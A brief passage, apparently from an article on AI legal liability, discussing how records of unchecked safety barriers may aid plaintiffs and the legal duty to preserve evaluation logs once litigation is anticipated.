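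Registers can also help a plaintiff making Bonta's argument, if an entry shows that a developer relied on a barrier it had never checked. Some companies may therefore prefer to write less down. But destroying records after an incident is riskier. ComplexDiscovery points out that a company may have a legal duty to preserve evaluation logs once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Under the federal rules, a court can impose its most serious sanctions if the company lost electronic evidence intending to keep it from its opponent.
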